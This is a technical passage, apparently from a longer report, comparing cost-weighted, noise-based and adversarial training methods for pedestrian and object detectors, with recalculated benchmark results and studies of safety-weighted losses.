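Reweighting helped only slightly here. The paper's own method missed almost as many malignant lesions as the plain classifier, but it raised far fewer false alarms, about one for each malignant lesion it found. At a cost ratio of 10, finding one more malignant lesion would be worth up to ten more false alarms, so the method probably still labelled lesions benign too readily.

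Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built a network that gives guarantees for the sensitive class only. Its score is a convex function, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl and never falls below any of its tangent planes. The network answers "pedestrian" when the score is above zero. The score and its slope at one patch then limit how quickly the score can fall nearby, and in the simplest version the answer stays "pedestrian" for every change smaller than

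r = score / steepness of the score

With a score of 3 and a steepness of 2, r is 1.5. Nothing limits how quickly the score can rise, so there is no matching guarantee for "clear". There is also no guarantee for pedestrians that the network already misses.

Computing r takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For pictures of cats and dogs, this took 0.0018 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. The guaranteed radii were about as good as those of other methods, and often better when the researchers measured a change by summing the changes to all the pixels.

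The convex shape restricts what the network can learn. In the simplest version, any blend of two "clear" patches must also be "clear", so the network cannot represent a region of pedestrian patches surrounded by clear ones. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that such a network could separate all the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, but the one they trained got only 73.4% of them right. For this task they added a fixed first step that also gives the network each pixel's distance from the average brightness, which allows more complicated regions.

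### Adversarial training aimed at random changes

Ordinary adversarial training starts from a random point within ε of an image, takes several small steps in directions that raise the loss, and trains on the result. Two recent methods use a similar search but are meant to produce classifiers that withstand more random changes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced AT-PR in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025). This method looks for the altered version of an input with the most room around it in which the network gets every input wrong. Suppose that the network gets two groups of altered versions of a pedestrian patch wrong, a tiny group with a loss of 5 and a much larger one with a loss of 1.5. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the tiny group because its loss is higher, although a random change is far more likely to land in the large group, which AT-PR looks for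 instead. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) compares this to seeking the "widest peak" instead of the tallest.

Nobody can solve this search exactly for a real network, so AT-PR runs several ordinary searches from different starting points, estimates how far each harmful version lies from the decision boundary, and trains on the one furthest inside the wrong region. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured 160 seconds per epoch for AT-PR on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training and 3 for corruption training.

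*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, draws altered images at random but favours harmful ones. An altered image with loss L and squared distance D from the original appears with a probability proportional to

e^(b × L − a × D)

where a and b are fixed numbers. To draw such an image, the program starts from a random picture and repeatedly adds noise and moves towards a better combination of high loss and short distance. Training then multiplies each image's loss by a weight proportional to e^(−b × L).

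The weight exactly offsets the preference for harmful images, so an image that is seven times as likely to appear because of its high loss gets one seventh of the weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of altered copies of each image grows, the training step approaches the average step under the distance distribution alone. They use Gaussian noise for this distribution, so the theoretical method is another form of corruption training.

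To save time, the practical method instead draws one altered copy of each image and compares the weights across all the images in a batch. With a large b, the easiest images would get nearly all the weight, a failure that the researchers call weight collapse. They prevent it by replacing b in the weights with a much smaller number, such as 0.001. An altered image with a loss of 5 then gets 99.5% of the weight of one with a loss of zero. The weights therefore have little effect, and the network trains on harmful images almost as it would in adversarial training.

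It is therefore unclear how much the weights contribute. For one large network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, removing the weights lowered accuracy under the strongest noise from 67.1% to 64.0%. A smaller network's accuracy in the same test was 59.8% with or without them. If the weights were as nearly equal as 0.001 implies, the three-point difference may be due more to chance variation between training runs than to the weights.

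Neither method penalizes errors on one class more than errors on another. A team adding a cost ratio to probabilistic adversarial training should apply it after calculating the weights. If a ratio of c = 100 multiplies the loss inside the exponent instead, the weight on a pedestrian example with a loss of 5 falls by 39%, and the worst misses count for less than they should.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

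A network can lower a heavily weighted loss by giving every patch a high score, so that it labels everything a pedestrian. The loss alone may not reveal this, so engineers should compare it with the loss of a classifier that gives every patch the same score. If half the patches contain pedestrians and c = 100, the best constant score is 0.99, which gives an average loss of 2.8. A network with a held-out loss near 2.8 has learned almost nothing, even though it misses no pedestrians. The problem is clear from its false-alarm rate, which is close to 100%.

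Guarantees can also look excellent for a classifier that puts every input in the sensitive class, because, as Pfrommer and colleagues note, its guaranteed radius is unlimited. They compared methods only after setting each one's threshold so that both classes had the same accuracy on unaltered inputs.

**The loss varies widely between batches.** If 1% of patches contain pedestrians, 37% of batches of 100 patches contain none, and when c = 100, a batch with three pedestrians moves the parameters sharply in one direction. Larger batches and smaller steps help. In their weighted experiment, Wang and colleagues used a step size one-twentieth of the one they used for unweighted digits, and trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 50.

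Another remedy is to fill half of every batch with pedestrians. They then appear 99 times as often, relative to clear patches, as they do in the collection. This provides nearly all of the intended weight of 100, so the weight in the loss should be about 1. Leaving it at 100 would make a miss count almost 10,000 times as much as a false alarm.

**Training with noise protects less well against stronger noise.** In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, then added noise to the test images that it had classified correctly. The network was right 99.1% of the time with changes of up to 0.03, but only 70.5% of the time with changes of up to 0.12. The training had helped, since an ordinary network scored 97.6% and 47.1%, but a test at 0.03 alone would have missed the drop in accuracy. Engineers can detect such drops by repeating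 step 6 with several strengths of noise, and with blur, fog and darkness that were not used in training.

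## The cost in accuracy

Training on perturbed images usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean ones, and a high cost ratio adds false alarms. A single accuracy figure combines these two effects. It can also fall only slightly when accuracy on one class falls a lot.

### Chosen false alarms and lost accuracy

With a cost ratio c above 1, engineers accept extra false alarms to avoid misses. This is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than c extra false alarms per avoided miss. In the earlier bell-curve example, raising c from 1 to 10 adds about three false alarms per avoided miss, which is worthwhile at c = 10. Training on Gaussian noise as well adds about 29 per further avoided miss, so it is worthwhile only if the inputs on the road are noisy too.

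Engineers can undo such a trade by raising the threshold, unless training has changed which evidence the classifier uses, as in the body shape and texture example.

A team can measure the accuracy lost to robustness alone by setting the thresholds of an ordinary and a robust classifier so that both raise the same number of false alarms on clean images, then comparing how many pedestrians each one misses.

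### An example where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε, labelled alternately "clear" and "pedestrian". The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs a classifier gets wrong. The robust error, which is the adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss, is the share it gets wrong after some change of at most ε.

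A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a natural error of zero. But every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so a permitted change can always flip the answer. A classifier that always answers "pedestrian" is wrong on half the inputs, and no change makes it worse:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0% | 100% | 100% |
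| Always answers "pedestrian" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The boundary error in the middle column is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For any classifier,

robust error = natural error + boundary error

This is the same split as in the perimeter equation earlier, where ε times the perimeter is the boundary error.

With equal costs, always answering "clear" would do as well as always answering "pedestrian". With a cost ratio of 10, the worst-case cost per 1,000 inputs is 500 for always answering "pedestrian", 5,000 for always answering "clear" and 5,500 for following the stripes.

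Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. It minimises the sum of two terms: the ordinary loss on the original image and a penalty on how much the output can change within ε. A weight on the penalty sets how much accuracy to give up for robustness. The penalty compares the network's outputs with each other, not with the true label. If the network misses a pedestrian, the penalty favours the same wrong answer on all nearby images, and only the first term trains the network towards the right one. A team that uses TRADES with a cost ratio has to apply the ratio to that first term.

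### How much of the conflict comes from the definition

In the striped example, a permitted change can move an input into a stripe where the correct answer is different. A classifier that gives the new correct answer still adds to the robust error, because the definition keeps the old label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2019), consider this a mistake in the definition. They count a change only if a reference classifier, such as a person looking at the picture, would give the original and altered inputs the same label. Under their definition, the classifier that follows the stripes has no adversarial risk. They also prove that if the reference classifier is the most accurate one possible, minimising any weighted sum of the natural risk and their adversarial risk gives a classifier with the highest possible accuracy.

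They also showed that the usual definition causes no conflict if there is a margin, meaning that no input lies within ε of a point where the best answer is different. They tested this with two squares in a plane, separated by a gap of 2. In one square 70% of the points had the first label, and in the other 70% had the second, so the best possible error was 30%. Adversarially trained linear classifiers kept this error for every ε up to 1, half the width of the gap. For larger ε the error could rise. They also proved that without a margin, putting enough weight on robustness always reduces accuracy.

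*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same objection to probabilities. Suppose 90% of patches like the original show a pedestrian, but only 5% of patches like its altered version do. The usual objective compares the network's output on the altered patch with 90%. The paper's self-consistent robust error compares it with 5%, so a network that outputs the true probability everywhere has an error of zero.

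Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so Pang and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. They prove that, for suitable measures of distance between probabilities,

self-consistent robust error ≤ usual robust error + C

where C depends only on the data. Training cannot change C, so minimising the bound means minimising the usual robust error with a different measure of distance. In the example, the target for the altered patch is 90% again.

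For images from a car's camera, the original label is often still correct even after the image changes. Changing enough pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, but a pedestrian hidden by fog is still on the road. If fog makes a patch with a person in it look like empty road, the answer "clear" is a miss, even if everyone who looks at the picture would agree with it. Changing the definition of an error so that this miss no longer counts would not make the road safer. The false alarms needed to avoid the miss do reduce accuracy, because the fog has destroyed information that the classifier needed.

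Changed labels probably do not explain most of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on small photographs either. Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, point out that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls even when each pixel can change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which they consider too little to noticeably change what a picture shows. They attribute the loss to networks too small to be both accurate and robust. Their method tries to keep altered images from crossing the boundary of the best possible classifier. It kept clean accuracy above 90%, with worst-case accuracy comparable to that of other methods.

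Typical results at the time were lower. Pang and colleagues put them at 95% clean and 0% worst-case accuracy for ordinary training, and 85% and 50% for adversarial training. With a much larger network and many synthetic training images, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached about 94% and 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). This supports the view that small networks and limited data account for much of the loss. They also estimated that human accuracy on such images would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels, so changes of 8 levels are not always as harmless as Kim and Wang assume.

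Even where accuracy and robustness are compatible, ordinary training may not find a classifier that has both. Suggala and colleagues prove this for data that vary in only a few of many dimensions. The inputs are always zero in the remaining dimensions, so training never adjusts the weights there from their random starting values. The resulting classifier can be perfectly accurate, yet tiny changes can make it misclassify at least 95% of inputs.

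Suppose 8,100 pixel values carry no information, but a classifier gives each a weight of 1/90 or −1/90. An adversary who changes each value by 0.03 in the most harmful direction moves the score by 8,100 × 0.03/90 = 2.7. Random changes of up to 0.03 mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.02. A classifier that random noise barely affects can therefore still be defenceless against an adversary.

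### Accuracy on small photographs

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on clean images, two on random noise of different strengths, and one on worst-case changes of up to about 8 levels:

| Training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Worst-case accuracy, training images | Worst-case accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
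| Natural | 98.7% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise up to 8 levels | 98.0% | 92.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise up to 25 levels | 93.7% | 87.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, up to 8 levels | 96.3% | 88.1% | 67.3% | 40.1% |

Training on weak noise lowered clean test accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, increasing errors by about 10%. Training on strong noise lowered it by 5.0 points, increasing errors by 70%. On images with weak noise, the network trained on that noise was 3.0 points more accurate than the natural network, so it makes fewer errors overall if more than about 19% of images are that noisy. For strong noise, the gain was 32.3 points and the threshold is about 13%.

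The network trained on strong noise was more accurate on strongly noisy test images (89.9%) than on clean ones (87.9%), probably because its training data included almost no clean images. Varying the noise strength during training, as suggested earlier for distant pedestrians, would add nearly clean images and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy about as much as strong noise did. It raised the natural error by 4.8 points, from 7.1% for the natural network to 11.9%, and nearly halved the boundary error, from 92.9% to 48.0%. Its robust error, the sum of the two, is 59.9%. The true boundary error may be higher, since the search for harmful changes took only seven steps per image and can miss some.

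Adversarial training is a poor choice if only random noise matters. The adversarially trained network classified 88.1% of test images correctly with weak noise and 86.1% with strong noise. Networks trained on the same noise they were tested on scored 4.3 and 3.8 percentage points higher, and their training took about a sixth of the time.

### The gap between training and test images

Worst-case accuracy also generalizes poorly to new images. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of the test images, a gap of 27.2 points. The networks trained on noise had a gap of 5.7 points under that noise, about the same as the natural network's 5.8 points on clean images. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial accuracy was 97% on CIFAR-10's training images and 47% on its test images.

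They offer a mathematical reason. For the natural and the statistically robust risk, they derive an upper limit on the gap that grows with the logarithm of the number of units in the network's widest layer. No such limit is available for the adversarial risk. In the adversarial case, a standard measure of how easily a family of classifiers can fit random labels grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of input values. That square root is 63% larger for a greyscale pedestrian patch, which has 8,192 values, than for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. A high value of this measure makes overfitting possible but not certain, so the theory only suggests that the gap would be wider for larger images.

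### Robust on every copy or on none

Two classifiers with the same average accuracy under noise can distribute their errors very differently. Wang and colleagues estimated, for each CIFAR-10 test image, how often a network classified noisy copies of it correctly. Both the noise-trained and the adversarially trained network were right on practically all copies of more than 80% of the images. On the remaining images, the adversarially trained network was nearly always right on every copy or on none, while for many of them the noise-trained network was right on only some copies.

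Suppose two pedestrian classifiers each miss 10% of noisy patches. The first misses half the noisy copies of 20% of pedestrians, and the second misses every noisy copy of 10% of them. Sensor noise is new in every frame. If nothing else changes over three frames, the first classifier misses 2.5% of pedestrians in all three, and the second misses 10%. A car that reacts to a single detection is therefore safer with the first classifier.

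A car that brakes only after three detections in a row would do better with the second classifier, which would detect 90% of pedestrians three times in a row, compared with 82.5% for the first. The value of partial robustness therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the classifier's outputs.

### Recalculating the results of PRBench

In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on seven image collections, using 229 networks. They conclude instead that adversarial training generally protects better against random noise than methods designed for that purpose, and they suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods.

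Training on uniform noise reduced clean accuracy far less than standard adversarial training did. For a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.85% after ordinary training, 94.17% after training on uniform noise and 83.83% after standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues measured each network's robustness to random noise only on images it had classified correctly without noise, so a network with lower clean accuracy was scored on a smaller and probably easier set.

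They justify this by arguing that a network which keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. They quote another paper's rule that for a misclassified image "the robustness should be 0". But scoring such images as zero is different from leaving them out. To score them as zero, one multiplies the published robustness by the clean accuracy. The result is the share of all test images that the network gets right both without noise and with it. Noise of size 0.03 changes each pixel by up to about 8 levels, 0.08 by up to 20 and 0.12 by up to 31:

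| Training | Clean accuracy | Right with noise of 0.03 | Right with noise of 0.08 | Right with noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

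KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that searches for the altered image on which the network's output differs most from its output on the original. AT-PR, described earlier, searches for large groups of harmful changes.

By this measure, noise training is clearly better at a noise strength of 0.03, where even ordinary training beats every adversarial method. At 0.12, training with uniform noise does much worse. Training with Gaussian noise ties with standard adversarial training, and KL-PGD and AT-PR are about three points better than both. The ranking depends on how strong the noise is and on whether errors on clean images count. They should count in pedestrian detection, because a person the car misses in a clean image is in as much danger as one it misses in a noisy image.

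Part of the advantage of training on Gaussian rather than uniform noise probably comes from Gaussian noise being stronger at the same nominal size. Every network in this comparison was less accurate on Gaussian noise than on uniform noise of that size, so training on it was harder. Testing on Gaussian noise also favours adversarial training more than testing on uniform noise does. On Gaussian noise, the Gaussian-trained network is more accurate than standard adversarial training at 0.08 (86.1% to 81.0%) but less accurate at 0.12 (65.8% to 76.7%).

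Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of images that a network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03. Uniform noise again came first at this low noise level, but ordinary training fell slightly behind KL-PGD. With clean errors included, the shares were 89.4% for uniform noise, 85.9% for KL-PGD, 85.2% for ordinary training and 82.2% for standard adversarial training.

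The result also depends on the network. *PRBench* includes five transformers pretrained on other images. At 0.12, training on uniform noise gave four of them a higher share of correct answers than standard adversarial training did. For the largest, ViT-L, the share was 89.1% with uniform noise, 85.6% with standard adversarial training and 86.7% with ordinary training. KL-PGD did better than uniform noise on the smallest transformer and about equally well on two others. A team that can start from a large pretrained network may have less to gain from adversarial training than results on smaller networks suggest.

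Noise training cannot replace adversarial training when someone attacks the classifier deliberately. Under a strong set of attacks with changes of up to 8 levels, the medium-sized network trained on uniform noise got every image wrong, while the one with standard adversarial training got 46.3% of all test images right. *PRBench* counts images misclassified without an attack as errors in this figure, but not in its figures for random noise.

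The gap between training and test images was again smaller after training on noise. At 0.03, robustness to random changes was 4.8 points higher on the training images than on the test images after training on uniform noise, and 11.4 points higher after standard adversarial training. A small gap alone does not show that a method is good, since another adversarial method in the comparison had a gap of only 5.3 points but a clean accuracy of 74.0%.

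### When pedestrians lose more than the average

A small loss in average accuracy can fall almost entirely on one class. Kim and Wang give an example in which inputs are spread evenly over a unit square. Suppose the left half contains pedestrians, the rarer class, and the right half contains clear inputs. The most accurate classifier puts its boundary in the middle and makes no errors. The boundary that minimises the adversarial risk lies ε to the left of the middle, inside the pedestrian half, because errors on the rarer class add less to that risk.

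If pedestrians make up 1% of inputs and ε is 0.1, the robust classifier misses 20% of pedestrians, even on clean inputs. Overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.8%.

A cost ratio c reverses the direction in which the boundary moves only if it exceeds the ratio of clear inputs to pedestrians. With 99 clear inputs for every pedestrian, the boundary would still move into the pedestrian half at c = 10. At c = 100 it would move by ε in the other direction, and the classifier would miss no pedestrians but raise false alarms on 20% of clear inputs. Filling half of each batch with pedestrians, as suggested earlier for steadier training, has the same effect as a weight of 99.

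The problem remains when the classes are equally common but one varies more than the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied linear classifiers on two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, one wider than the other. The wider class is harder to classify because more of its members lie far from its centre. They prove that adversarial training raises the clean error of the wider class and lowers that of the narrower one, as long as ε is too small for the two centres to meet.

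Pedestrians may well be the wider class, since they differ in size, posture and clothing and are often partly hidden. Suppose they follow a bell curve with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.8, and clear inputs follow one with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.4. The classes are equally common, and the classifier has a single boundary. The best boundary under each objective gives these error rates on clean inputs:

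| Training objective | Misses, c = 1 | False alarms, c = 1 | Misses, c = 10 | False alarms, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 17.2% |
| Gaussian noise, s = 0.5 | 8.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 36.1% |
| Worst case, ε = 0.25 | 8.2% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, both robust objectives increase misses and reduce false alarms, which is the opposite of erring on the safe side. In both cases, this happens because the clear inputs are close together, so a little noise or a small worst-case change pushes many of them across a nearby boundary. Moving the boundary towards the pedestrians therefore prevents more false alarms than it adds misses.

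A high enough cost ratio c reverses this. In the example, noise training produces fewer misses than natural training at the same c only when c exceeds about 2.7, and worst-case training does so only when c exceeds about 6.1. The wider the pedestrian class is compared with the clear class, the more a team needs to check that its cost ratio exceeds the threshold for its training method.

Xu and colleagues also found large differences between classes in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, although the dataset has the same number of images of each class. An adversarially trained network classified 93% of clean car pictures correctly but only 65% of cat pictures. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 67% for cars and 17% for cats. To reduce these differences, the researchers monitor each class during training and give those that fall behind a higher weight or a larger ε.

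However, the extra weight has to be large enough. In the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, it offset only a small part of the misses that noise training with smoothing had added.

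## Evidence from pedestrian and object detectors

Most of the results so far come from single patches or small photographs. Researchers have also tried unequal penalties for errors and perturbed inputs on detectors that search whole scenes, but nearly always in separate studies.

These studies usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so for pedestrians it is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one score by averaging precision over all levels of recall.

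### Weighting each pedestrian by danger

In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues changed the loss of two one-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, to give more weight to pedestrians in greater danger. They started from the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss on each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the score for the right answer. One-stage detectors examine thousands of places in every picture, nearly all of them empty, and this factor stops the easy examples from dominating training. With the usual γ = 2, an example with a score of 0.9 keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss, and one with a score of 0.1 keeps 81%.

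The safety-adapted version lowers the exponent for pedestrians in danger:

loss on a pedestrian = − α × (1 − q)^(2 − κ) × ln q

Here α is a fixed weight, and κ measures the danger on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the pedestrian's distance d from the car with the earliest time t at which the two could collide:

κ = ( 2κₜ + κ_d ) / 3, with κₜ = 1 − (t / t_max)² and κ_d = 1 − (d / d_max)²

Each term is zero beyond its limit, t_max or d_max. To find t, the researchers calculate the area the pedestrian could reach within a given time and the part of its lane the car could reach, then take the first moment at which the two overlap. This calculation uses recorded positions and speeds, but only during training. The finished detector uses only the camera image.

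Suppose the limits are 5 seconds and 40 m. A person 20 m away whom the car could hit in 1.5 seconds has κₜ = 0.91 and κ_d = 0.75, so κ is 0.86. A person 5 m in front of a stationary car has κₜ = 0 because the car would never reach them, but their distance still gives them a κ of 0.33. Lyssenko and colleagues included distance because a slow car may speed up.

The effect of κ depends on the score, unlike that of a cost ratio. Raising κ from 0 to 1 multiplies the loss by 10 for a pedestrian with a score of 0.9, but only by 1.1 for one with a score of 0.1, whom the detector is about to miss. At a score of 0.5, the loss becomes about 1.4 times as steep, so with a threshold of 0.5 the boundary moves only as far as it would with a cost ratio of 1.4. Below a score of about 0.24, the loss becomes slightly less steep, so training does a little less to raise the scores of the most badly missed people.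 The new loss mainly makes the detector more confident about endangered people whom it already partly recognises.

Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, using only the front camera. They called a pedestrian critical if the car could hit them within 1.7 seconds and they were less than 20 m away. This applied to 159 of the pedestrians in the validation set, or about 2%. Another 1,126 were within 20 m but had more time, and counted as potentially critical. The researchers also trained both detectors with γ = 1 for everyone, to check whether singling out the endangered pedestrians made a difference:

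| Detector and loss | Critical pedestrians missed, out of 159 | Recall, critical | Recall, potentially critical | Recall, non-critical | Precision, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, γ = 2 | 19 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 44.1% | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet, γ = 1 | 16 | 89.9% | 77.5% | 41.1% | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 15 | 90.6% | 80.3% | 43.3% | 77.8% |
| FCOS, γ = 2 | 13 | 91.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% | 31.6% |
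| FCOS, γ = 1 | 27 | 83.0% | 79.6% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 8 | 95.0% | 87.8% | 64.4% | 32.2% |

With the safety-adapted loss, RetinaNet found four more critical pedestrians and FCOS found five more, and precision hardly changed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and some of the 159 critical pedestrians may be the same person in successive frames. With RetinaNet, setting γ = 1 for every pedestrian achieved three quarters of the gain, though it missed more of the non-critical pedestrians. The FCOS result is more convincing, because the same setting doubled the number of critical pedestrians FCOS missed. The safety-adapted loss also improved FCOS's detection at every level of visibility, not only for people in plain view.

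The precision figures cover all boxes, not only those in the critical zone, because false boxes have no recorded position. The researchers left the danger of false alarms to future work. They also did not compare the new loss with the old detector run at a lower threshold, which might have found the same four or five people.

In a further test, the researchers set κ using either distance or collision time alone. With distance alone, both detectors found as many critical pedestrians as before, and the researchers concluded that distance alone may be a reasonable substitute. However, precision fell from 77.8% to 72.1% for RetinaNet and from 32.2% to 29.1% for FCOS. RetinaNet raised about a third more false alarms per correct detection.

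The loss affects only how the detector classifies a box, not where it places the box. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) extends the idea to position, with a loss that gives more weight to the parts of an object that matter most for the car's safety.

### Pricing misses by their effect on collisions

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, measured the harm of a missed detection by what happens afterwards. Their system detects other aircraft in camera images, and a controller makes the plane climb or descend if it is on a collision course. For each situation, they calculated the harm of a miss as the difference between how close the two aircraft would be expected to come with and without a detection at that moment.

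The penalty for a missed detection is highest when there is just enough time to get out of the way. It is lower when a collision has become unavoidable, and also when the other aircraft is far off, because the detector will have more chances to spot it. By contrast, the κ of Lyssenko and colleagues keeps rising until the pedestrian is right in front of the car. The best weights for a car probably lie between these two, since braking too late to avoid a person still makes the impact less severe.

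Corso and colleagues used the price in two ways. They added it to the loss, which became

ordinary loss + λ × (1 − q) × price of a miss

where q is the score for "aircraft present" and λ sets how much the price matters. They also generated training images mostly of situations in which a miss is expensive, instead of spreading them evenly. They then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the aircraft would pass within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally of each other if neither took action.

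Choosing images by how serious a mistake on them would be reduced these near-collisions by 33%. The new loss alone helped only slightly, and using both reduced them by 37%. The loss gives existing images more weight but adds no new ones, which may explain why choosing the images helped much more.

On a separate set of evenly spread images, the detector trained with both methods had 39% recall and 79% precision, compared with 38% and 78% for the ordinary one. The system had over a third fewer near-collisions, but a test that counted all misses equally would have shown practically no improvement. The stable precision also shows that the detector had not simply started to report aircraft more often.

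The new loss improved results far more in a simpler task, in which a network had to keep a pendulum upright using noisy pictures of it. The average time before the pendulum fell rose from 234 to 492 steps, out of a possible 500. When the researchers based the penalty almost entirely on the worst possible futures, the average dropped to 391. They think this was because nearly every position then seemed bound to end in a fall, whatever the network's output. Engineers who use worst-case outcomes to set the penalty for missing a pedestrian could have the same problem.

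Corso and colleagues did not penalize false alarms, reasoning that an unnecessary climb wastes time but does not make a collision more likely. Unnecessary braking, however, can make a collision more likely when another car is close behind.

### Adversarial training on everyday photographs

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, retrained YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, on photographs altered to mislead it. The photographs came from VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes of everyday objects, including people. Some alterations made the detector give objects the wrong label, while others disrupted both the labels and the positions of the boxes. The scores are average precision, averaged over the 20 classes:

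| Images used for retraining | Clean images | Strong label perturbation | Label and position perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| Weak label perturbation | 75.4% | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| Strong label perturbation | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| Label and position perturbation | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| Three quarters label and position, one quarter strong label | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

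Retraining raised the score under the most damaging perturbation from 8.3% to 69.1%, and the same detector lost only 2.3 points on clean images. Training on strong label perturbations lowered the clean-image score the most, to 68.7%. Training on a mix of the two kinds of perturbation gave nearly the best protection against both. Adding clean images to the training set helped little. When they made up three quarters of it, one detector regained about two points on clean images but lost 30 under a perturbation it had not trained on.

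Winter and colleagues also measured the share of objects that the detector found and labelled correctly. For the detector trained on label and position perturbations, this share fell from 83.8% to 82.2% on clean images and rose from 22.3% to 78.1% on perturbed ones. This measure is closer to a miss rate than average precision is, but it pools all 20 classes. The share for pedestrians on clean images could have fallen much more than the average, as accuracy does for some classes in image classification.

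The test may also have been too easy. The detector trained on label and position perturbations scored 73.9% under one weaker perturbation and 73.5% on clean images. A detector is unlikely to do better on images designed to mislead it, so the perturbations were probably computed against the original detector and not recomputed for each retrained one.

In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) did tailor the perturbations to each retrained detector, and the results were much worse. On VOC, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, adversarial training lowered the clean score of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, from 80.4% to 58.5% and raised its score under perturbations aimed at its labels from 0.1% to only 19.0%. They also retested a method whose developers had reported 41.5% under perturbation, and a more careful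 search for harmful changes reduced its score to 0.7%.

Starting from a better backbone recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns the picture into features, and developers usually train it first on a large collection of labelled photographs. When that first stage used adversarial training, Faster R-CNN scored 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% on perturbed ones. The later training had to change the backbone slowly, at a tenth of the usual step size. At the full step size, the scores fell to 54.2% and 21.2%, and most of the benefit was lost.

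Scores fell proportionally most for small objects. On COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, Li, Chen and Hu allowed changes of up to 4 levels and used a stricter score that also rewards accurate boxes. Even with the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN's clean score fell by 38% for small objects, from 24.3% to 15.0%, and by 23% for large ones, from 52.6% to 40.7%. Two other detectors showed the same pattern. Small objects in COCO cover less than about 32 by 32 pixels, so a pedestrian up to roughly 50 pixels tall would fall into this group, as would many of those in the Los Angeles recordings described earlier.

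The perturbations mainly caused misses and false alarms on background. The researchers did not publish separate rates for people, so their results do not show whether adversarial training reduced misses or false alarms more.

The choice of detector may matter as much as the training. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, perturbations that disrupted both labels and positions cut the scores of six detectors without adversarial training by at least two thirds. DINO, a large transformer-based detector, lost between 15% and 40% of its score. However, the benchmark includes no perturbations computed against DINO itself.

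### Detecting people who wear misleading patterns

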